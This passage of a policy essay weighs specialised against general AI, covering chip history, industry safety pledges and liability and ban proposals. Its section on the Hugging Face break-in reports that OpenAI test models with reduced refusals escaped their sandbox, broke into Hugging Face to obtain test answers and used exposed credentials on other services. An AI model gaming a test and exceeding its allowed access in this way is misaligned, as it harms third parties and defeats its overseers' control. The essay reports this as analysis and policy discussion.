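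Cursor relied on models bought from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell coding agents of their own and could raise their prices. An open base model gave Cursor a way to reduce that dependence. This reason to specialise has little to do with the cost of unused ability.

These well-known companies aren't representative of their industries, but their choices fit the test results. Harvey's custom model lost its lead within about a year, as most models trained for a whole field have. Cursor's model competes on speed and price, where small specialised models have done best.

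### Driverless cars and new medicines

Some businesses have stayed specialised for much longer. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026. Its passengers pay for a journey, so they would not switch to a chatbot with limited driving ability. A rival would also need cars, permits, a safety record and years of driving data. Waymo trains large driving models and distils them into smaller ones that can run inside a car, and it has used Google's general model Gemini to train one component.

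Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, uses AI to design medicines. In 2024 it signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion if the projects succeed. Its models need expensive laboratory data. Its customers care whether a drug works, not what else the AI can do.

Alphabet owns Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, so it evidently expects specialised AI to make money in some markets. But it still develops Gemini, its general AI, and profits from Waymo's robotaxis could help pay for the next version.

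### How general computer chips won, and then lost ground

Computer chips are the closest precedent for Wang's forecast that general ability comes first and specialisation later. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) gives the fullest account. Early electronic devices, such as radios, did one job each. Even ENIAC, a 1946 computer that could in theory calculate anything, mostly produced artillery tables, because its operators had to rewire it for each new calculation. Later computers stored their instructions in memory, so the same hardware could run many programs.

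Sales of these universal processors then paid for research, which led to better chips, more buyers and more research. By one estimate, their performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971. A specialised chip could be much faster at one kind of calculation, but it cost a lot to design and had fewer buyers. As of 2018, making one with the latest technology cost about $80 million. By the time it had paid for itself, universal chips might have caught up.

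A simplified version of Thompson and Spanuth's model shows how much the speed of improvement matters. Suppose that a specialised chip starts out S times as fast as a universal one and stays at that speed for T years. For the same money, a buyer could instead have a series of universal chips whose performance grows at a yearly rate r. The specialised chip does more work in total if

S × T > ((1 + r)^T − 1) / ln(1 + r).

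The left side is the work the specialised chip does over the period, and the right side is the work the improving universal chips do. At the peak of Moore's law, the trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, universal chips improved by 48% a year, so over ten years a specialised chip would have to start out more than 12.6 times as fast as a universal chip to be worth buying. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, it would need to be only about 1.5 times as fast.

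Thompson and Spanuth also estimated how many specialised chips a company would have to make to justify the cost of designing them.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when universal chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown most helped chips with a small advantage. The number needed fell by a factor of 12 for a chip that was twice as fast, compared with a factor of five to six for one that was 100 times as fast. If specialised AI has only a modest advantage, as Smith's full-time nail-makers did, its prospects depend heavily on how fast general AI improves.

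Specialised chips did spread. The graphics processor, or GPU, runs at about a third of the speed of a universal processor but does around 100 times as many calculations at once. NVIDIA estimated in 2017 that a GPU made one deep-learning program at least 35 times as fast. In 2018, for the first time, new entries to the list of the 500 largest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from universal ones.

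The cycle that had favoured universal chips reversed. Because progress slowed, people began replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. Sales then paid for less of the research, even though each new generation of factories cost more. Thompson and Spanuth warn that this leaves some users in a "slow lane" of universal chips that barely improve, because their calculations don't suit special hardware or there are too few of them to justify designing it.

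The GPU also complicates the comparison with AI. It specialises in a way of calculating that turned out to suit many programs, and researchers adapted their algorithms to use it. Companies now train and run general-purpose AI on GPUs. Specialisation in the hardware therefore made the software running on it more general.

### Whether AI has reached the same point

General AI still seems to be improving rapidly. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in June 2026, and $8 and $40 for the better Fable 5.2 in November. A dollar therefore bought 25% more tokens after five months. At that pace, it would buy about 70% more after a year, not counting the improvement in quality. Universal chips, by comparison, improved by 48% a year at their peak. One price cut is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit to win customers.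 But the cut shows no sign of a slowdown like the one to 8% a year that helped specialised chips.

Companies may not have to wait for progress in general models to slow before they specialise, because fine-tuning a small model costs much less than designing a specialised chip. When a better base model appears, a company can fine-tune that one instead, as Cursor did with Kimi, but it can't update a finished chip in the same way. This may be why small models for fixed tasks are already competitive while general models are still improving fast.

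AI progress also might never slow down the way chip progress did. Chip-makers ran into physical limits on how small and fast transistors could be. Nobody knows where the equivalent limit for AI lies, and an automated AI researcher might keep progress going for longer. A clear sign of a slowdown would be customers keeping an old general model because the new one isn't worth the trouble of switching, just as people began to keep their computers for six years.

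The chip precedent supports Wang's view of the order of events, but the timing is less encouraging. Universal processors improved rapidly for more than 30 years until, around 2005, shrinking transistors stopped making them faster, which had been one of the main sources of progress. If general AI kept improving for even a third as long, companies would have good commercial reasons to make it more capable for a decade, and a later shift to specialised systems would not reduce the risks taken in the meantime.

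## How well the industry has regulated itself

If general AI keeps improving for another decade, its safety during that time will depend partly on self-regulation, the limits that companies set and enforce on themselves without being legally required to. Tegmark argued that the industry had proved incapable of this, citing four rules for powerful AI. Tegmark presented these rules in April 2023 as a summary of older advice on avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI, until people can't keep up.

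No company had agreed to follow the four rules, so a company that ignored them wasn't breaking a promise. The rules are still relevant because three of them would have limited what AI could do, what it could access or who could use it, much as Wang's proposal would.

### The four rules

Tegmark's first rule was not to teach AI to code, because an AI that can program can help to improve itself. Companies were already breaking it in 2023, and programming has since become one of the main things they sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By September 2026, he thought that AI progress had sped up sharply since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

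The world has also gained a lot from AI that can program. The same skill helps defenders find and fix security flaws, and it let a model translate the Navier–Stokes proof into a language a computer could check. Even Moonshot, which removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, kept the model's ability to program.

The second rule was not to connect AI to the internet. Tegmark wanted AI to learn only the minimum it needed to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power. The rule covers both a model's training data and what it can access after training. Developers break it by pre-training models on internet text and by selling agents with internet access, such as OpenAI's Dots.

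This rule is the most relevant to Wang's forecast because a model that had learned only the minimum would be close to a specialised AI. Companies broke it because training on a wide range of text makes a model more capable and internet access makes it more useful. For example, internet access lets a model give a doctor current sources on a drug or tell a shopper today's price.

Tegmark also advised against offering a public API (application programming interface), which lets outside programmers build a model into their own software and could be used by criminals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through APIs. Some other developers go further and publish a model's weights, so anyone can run or alter the model.

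Breaking this rule has probably increased the number of specialised products. A small company that can't afford to train a leading model can rent one through an API and adapt it, as Harvey did for law and Cursor did for programming. But the rented model is a general one, so the fees also help fund the next general model.

The last rule was not to start an arms race, because a race leads everyone to put speed ahead of safety. No company can keep this rule by itself once others are racing. Tegmark complained in 2023 that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed to a proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. But he blamed commercial and geopolitical pressure, not bad intentions, and accepted that no company could pause alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading American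 developers were coming to think that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single lab could risk going first.

The race has given customers lower prices and better models. Faster progress could also save lives if AI brings forward new treatments. Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm delay could do seriously, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

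### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI came forward and said its own models had done it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work in order to measure their full ability. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

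The models also got into four accounts on four other online services, using login details that someone had left exposed. News reports described this as the hacking of several more companies. OpenAI said that the models only read data in two of these accounts, and that it had seen no evidence of wider harm to the services. The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious.

Tegmark called the hacking incident a "canary in the coal mine" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He accepted that it had not caused enormous harm, but thought it showed where the technology was heading. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed other hacking incidents.

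OpenAI was trying to keep the models off the internet, as Tegmark's second rule requires, but they were good enough at programming to get round the limit. Giving them a single goal, to do well on one test, did not prevent this either, because they used a wide range of abilities to reach it. Giving a general model one job therefore does not make it a specialised AI, at least when the company has also switched off some of the model's safeguards, as OpenAI had here.

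The incident also provided an argument for open access. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. Delangue has a commercial interest in this view because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the models do seem to have been useful.

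### Were the early systems too weak to matter?

In the discussion under *A solution for AGI ASI safety*, Wang replied to Tegmark's list that the systems of 2024 were too weak for such limits to matter. Amodei (2026) takes a similar view of 2023 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so a pause would have given researchers little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

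Wang was probably right about the harm AI could do at the time. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in unprecedented, and the break-in required models that did not exist in 2024.

But if companies did without limits because their models were weak, they should have introduced limits as the models grew stronger. Instead, they mostly added more programming, more internet access and more agents that act for their owners. By the time a limit matters, customers rely on the ability it would remove, and the company has the most to lose by imposing it. Wang's reply is therefore a fair defence of what companies did in 2024, but it gives little reason to expect restraint later.

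### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies' own promises are a fairer test of self-regulation than rules they never adopted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks.

In a safety framework, a company names the model abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models against these thresholds and describes the safeguards it will add if a model gets close. In Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

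A company could keep such a promise and still sell a very general model, since the thresholds concern a few dangerous abilities rather than how many things the model can do. Even so, a promise to stop is among the most demanding forms of self-regulation, because a company that keeps it gives up a product it has already spent a great deal of money on.

### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest record of how companies have treated these promises. Tegmark chairs the institute, so the index isn't independent evidence for his view, though he did not set the grades. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Each expert could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential,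 so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- | F |
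| Z.ai | D- | D | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The July 2025 scores come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the last two columns give grades for July 2026. "Existential safety" covers a company's efforts to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The institute gives C- as the upper limit in this area in its summary, but the best grade on its scorecard is D+.

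The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as a firm in the two-firm game would. This is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which made no exception for what competitors do. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu AI, had not published a framework by June 2026, and the institute was still advising Mistral to publish a full one.

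Some of the existing frameworks lack numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. The institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI, but gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026 and began to look for defence work. The bans limited what the products were for, which is close to what Wang wants, but the companies dropped them when a large customer appeared.

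Whether the grades have improved depends on the starting point. Of the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026, six scored slightly higher the second time and only xAI scored lower. The institute changed some of its indicators between those two editions, however, so small differences mean little. Since the December 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have dropped to lower grades, and only Meta has moved up.

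Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts are well known for worrying about advanced AI, and a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades where the institute couldn't find the information elsewhere. The grades describe companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers not to read them as certificates of how safely a particular model behaves.

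None of this much affects the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare a company's old and new frameworks without relying on the panel. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in or companies' responses to it.

### What insiders say about the pressure

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them.

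More than a thousand frontier lab employees signed an open letter saying that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and signing required little sacrifice. But they are the people who would have to carry out any unilateral restraint, and they were telling the government that their employers could not be expected to manage it.

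Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI worse, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing part in building new AI. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

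His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once but, as one would expect of a company that believes it is in a race, left the other two until others would join in.

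Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably within days. Tegmark had criticised two of them in 2023 for not accepting a pause.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He said that even developers who were genuinely worried about AI were afraid to slow down, because competitors could pull ahead. Coxon gave up his job to say this, so self-interest is a less likely explanation for his testimony than for Amodei's.

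Amodei's company, Anthropic, may gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares publicly. A leader has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The commercial interest is more a reason to be wary of Amodei's remedy than to doubt his diagnosis, since few companies gain by telling customers and investors that commercial pressure makes their product more dangerous.

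### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* sets out:

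- The company monitors its models during training and use, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- Outside auditors or evaluators make their own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the reports.

The companies also pledged to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, clearly in response to the events of July.

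Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that ignores it risks bad publicity and the president's displeasure, but not a fine or a ban on its models. Trump planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the arrangement. On the same day, he said that he would not support guardrails or other limits on the technology, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to take them. The signatories left open whether the steps might become law "over time".

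Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but if the company has set itself an easy standard, passing the audit only shows that it meets that standard. The accord also doesn't limit how many abilities a model may have, so a company could pass every audit no matter how general its model is.

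Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, makes a broader case against self-regulation. She compares AI companies to Meta, which began various schemes to govern itself around 2018. Khan thinks these were mainly meant to stop the government from intervening, and says jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She also argues that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and several judges have let lawsuits against them go ahead.

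Khan writes that Amodei wants to let AI companies police themselves, which is a little unfair, because he also called on governments to require other companies to admit outside evaluators, and in November he proposed legislation. Her comparison with Meta also has limits, because OpenAI published an account of its models' break-in within days. But her point about existing law matters for the dispute between Wang and Tegmark, because companies broke Tegmark's rules and weakened their pledges while they were already liable for some of the harm they might cause. That liability was evidently not enough to stop them.

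Alex Pascal of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that the costs of the race fall on the American people. He is describing an externality, and a moral obligation does not add those costs to a company's accounts.

### Evidence of restraint

Companies have sometimes held back to their own disadvantage. On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the research prototype and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. Outsiders notice a broken pledge much more easily than a decision not to train a model, so the public record may make companies look less restrained than they are.

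Some companies also limit who can use their models' most dangerous abilities, which partly restores Tegmark's rule against public access. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations, and OpenAI has a similar programme for people who defend computer systems.

Companies have disclosed embarrassing incidents and let outsiders investigate them. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. All three published their findings in late August, although OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It is harder to give OpenAI full credit for its openness because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police. Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators that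 Amodei promised, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

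This mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. It should work best for practices that recruits care about and that require little sacrifice from the company. Using outside evaluators may well be one such practice. A promise to stop training is much harder to sustain this way, and the Safety Index lists Anthropic's own pause pledge among those that have been weakened. Amodei himself says the commercial race to the bottom is very real.

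Taken literally, then, Tegmark's claim that the industry cannot regulate itself is too strong. He seems to see some good signs too. When more than half of the companies answered his institute's latest survey, after showing hardly any interest in the early ones, he told Axios that "it shows that they care".

### From safety promises to product choices

The industry's safety record is only indirect evidence about whether companies will adopt specialised AI, because how well a company controls risk is separate from how broad its products are. Wang expects specialisation because it saves money, and a company that had broken its safety promises would still switch to small models if they did the same work for a tenth of the price. A careful company might also sell only general models, with slow releases, strict safeguards and in-house evaluators.

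The record does weaken the hope that companies will give up a general ability that customers would pay for. Programming, internet access and access for outside developers all sell well, and companies adopted all three against the advice that Tegmark summarised. Companies retreated from the pledge to pause, which could have meant giving up a whole generation of models. They have been more willing to publish frameworks, give evaluators access and delay a release, which require smaller sacrifices. When Anthropic restricted its most capable model, it kept the model general and sold a version with safeguards to everyone else at the same price.

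## What regulation could change

A law can change which kind of AI is most profitable. It can make general systems more expensive to release, slow their development or ban the most capable ones. It can also burden specialised systems, sometimes by accident. Most current proposals address danger, and few mention the range of tasks a system can do. Whether they would move companies towards specialised AI depends on how much they would ease the legal burden on companies that build narrower systems.

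### Tegmark's safety standards

Tegmark wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate medicines and aircraft. In *The Hopium Wars* he suggests tiered national standards, with few or no rules for tools that can do little harm, such as hammers, and strict rules for products as dangerous as fentanyl. AGI would stay off the market, like a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved, until its developer could quantify the risk of losing control of it and justify the estimate. The standards would cover development as well as sale, as existing rules do for laboratory work that could start a pandemic.

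Tegmark leaves open what the number should be, and his examples vary. In 2024 he wrote that a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown had to be below one in a million per year. In a late 2025 debate, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he put the limit at one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Such standards would penalise breadth only indirectly, because a broad system is harder to test. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million failure-free trials. At one cent per task, the price of the specialist in the earlier worked example, the trials would cost $30,000. A general model that does a thousand kinds of task might need three million trials of each, which would cost $300 million at ten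 cents per task.

This probably overstates the gap, because a tester can learn something about other tasks from success at one. A tester can also look for some of the worst failures, such as an AI copying itself to another computer, without testing every task. But a developer that could prove mathematically that its system stays under control could skip most of the trials and sell a very general system. Tegmark would not object, since his case for tool AI is about control.

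### Aguirre's plan

Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre sets out a much more detailed scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It would apply to systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks systems with a high degree of all three are the most dangerous, so they would carry the heaviest liability.

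| System | What it has | Liability under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Autonomy | Ordinary |
| Small language model | Generality | Ordinary |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Intelligence | Ordinary |
| Self-driving car | Autonomy and skill at one task | Ordinary, plus existing vehicle rules |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Autonomy and generality | Ordinary |
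| Brilliant adviser that cannot act | Generality and intelligence | Ordinary |
| AGI | All three | Strict, joint and several |

Under ordinary liability, a victim must show that the company was at fault. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. "Joint and several" means that every company responsible for the product is liable, and they settle among themselves who pays what. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and let judges halt dangerous work. A developer could return to ordinary liability by making a formal case that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

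Making a system narrow is therefore only one of several options, and a company would presumably choose whichever would lose it the fewest sales. OpenAI and Meta sell personal agents that act for their owners and do many kinds of task, so they might prefer to limit the agents' intelligence. Another company might sell a highly intelligent general adviser that leaves people to act on its advice. Neither product would be specialised. Aguirre also warns that developers who push hard on one of the three properties tend to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

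The plan's limits on computing could do more for specialised AI. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total or ran at more than 10¹⁸ per second. Models that exceeded 10²⁷ in total or 10²⁰ per second would be illegal. A system running at the legal speed limit would reach the legal limit on total operations in about 116 days. Regulators could adjust both the total and speed limits.

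Companies that couldn't make their models bigger would have to compete in another way. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects them to make smaller systems "better, more diverse, and more specialized". The history of computer chips gives this some support, since specialised chips spread when universal ones began improving more slowly, and a legal limit on computing would cause a similar slowdown in AI.

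The slowdown might not last. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for leading AI models, then after three years, 10²⁷ operations would achieve what took about 16 times as many at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would annoy more companies than the last.

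### When liability reverses the choice

Suppose a general system would earn a company $50 million more than a set of specialised ones, but has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, while the specialised systems have no such risk. If the company pays for none of the damage, it builds the general system. If it must pay for all the damage, the expected cost is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which makes the specialised systems $50 million more profitable on average.

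| Situation | Cost the company counts | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | General, by $50 million |
| Full liability | $100 million | Specialised, by $50 million |
| Company can pay only $2 billion | $20 million | General, by $30 million |
| Victims can prove fault 40% of the time | $40 million | General, by $10 million |
| Full liability; $30 million of safeguards cut the risk to 0.1% | $40 million | General, by $10 million |

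A company can't lose more than it has. In this example, any company with less than $5 billion to lose still does better with the general system, so full liability might deter a very large company but not a reckless start-up.

The difference between strict and ordinary liability also matters, because under ordinary liability victims must prove fault. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A Senate draft from September 2026 would also have given AI companies a duty of care, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Aguirre objects that fault is hard to trace in systems that nobody fully understands and that many companies help to build. If victims could prove fault only 40% of the time, the company in the example would go back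 to general AI.

In the last row, liability leads the company to add safeguards that cut the expected damage by 90%, but the company still sells a general system. Liability favours specialised AI only where narrowing a system is the cheapest way to make it safer.

Liability fails almost completely for the worst outcomes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who argued against Tegmark in the debate, gave the example of a pandemic that someone creates with a company's model. If the damage came to $100 trillion and the chance was one in 10,000, the expected loss to the world would be $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss would be only $100 million, or 1% of the world's. Payment also couldn't bring back the dead, and no court would exist to order it after human extinction. A law could require companies to buy insurance before a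 release, but insurers can't pay $100 trillion either.

Ball and Aguirre agree on this point but disagree on most others. Aguirre recommends starting with liability because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI law took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. He would then add licences, with requirements ranging from notification for the weakest systems to proof of safety before development for the most powerful.

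### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement also welcomes innovative AI tools. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

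This would remove the biggest reward companies are competing for, without specifying what they should build instead. A general AI that did most office work about as well as people would still be legal, and would probably still be more profitable than many specialised AIs.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar could go much further, depending on its wording. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading general models arguably meet this definition already, so the bill might remove them from the market and leave specialised AI as the main legal product. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* instead describes the bill as covering systems superior to humans in most domains,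 so many current models might remain legal.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though a new Congress meets in January.

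Ball's main objection is that nobody can define superintelligence in a statute without also banning things people want. He imagines an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up several sciences and beats any human at law and programming. He expected such an AI by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous. Some of this came early, when AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026. But models that were very good at programming also broke into Hugging Face, which makes it harder to assume such a system would be harmless.

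Tegmark replied that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It can list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and require companies to show that their products don't cause them. This answers the point about definitions, but it turns a ban into a licensing system, under which regulators could approve a superintelligence.

Ball also argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for some approved group, which would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious drawback of any ban meant to be temporary. Tegmark's conditions require scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, and it isn't obvious how they could without the experiments, though they might learn a good deal from weaker systems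 first.

Ball would rather let standards develop over a decade or more, as people gain experience and courts deal with the harm. Tegmark accepts that societies learned to make cars safe this way, but he thinks the method stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable. He notes that nobody lets shops sell hydrogen bombs in order to learn from the results.

For some dangers, Ball prefers to regulate the physical world rather than AI models. He helped with US policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, under which companies check whether a customer might be making a pathogen. This approach leaves AI developers free to build whatever they like and could work well against biological weapons, but it would do little about hacking, which needs no laboratory. Ball also accepts some regulation of models. He opposed one Californian safety bill in 2024 but supported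 a narrower one a year later, partly because he had concluded from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that the risks were growing.

### Amodei's speed limits

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published the outline of a law for leading AI developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its five elements:

- Companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Outsiders test the model, and the government can block it.
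- Independent evaluators work inside each company, with the same kind of access as employees.
- A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

None of this depends on how many kinds of task a model can do. In an earlier version, from June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, but only for models above a computing threshold. Most specialised models would fall below such a threshold, but so would small general ones.

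Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". Even if building the next model took no time, the wait would limit a company to four to six generations a year. Anthropic's last two leading models came out five months apart, so the wait would matter most if AI greatly sped up its own development. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said the plan wouldn't prevent a dramatic acceleration.

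A slower pace would help specialists a little. In the earlier worked example, a firm lost $36,000 because a better general model made its specialist obsolete after six months. If the wait delayed that model by three months, the loss would shrink to $9,000. The firm would still have done better to rent the general model.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. Tegmark wants them to demonstrate this first.

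### Does European law tax specialists?

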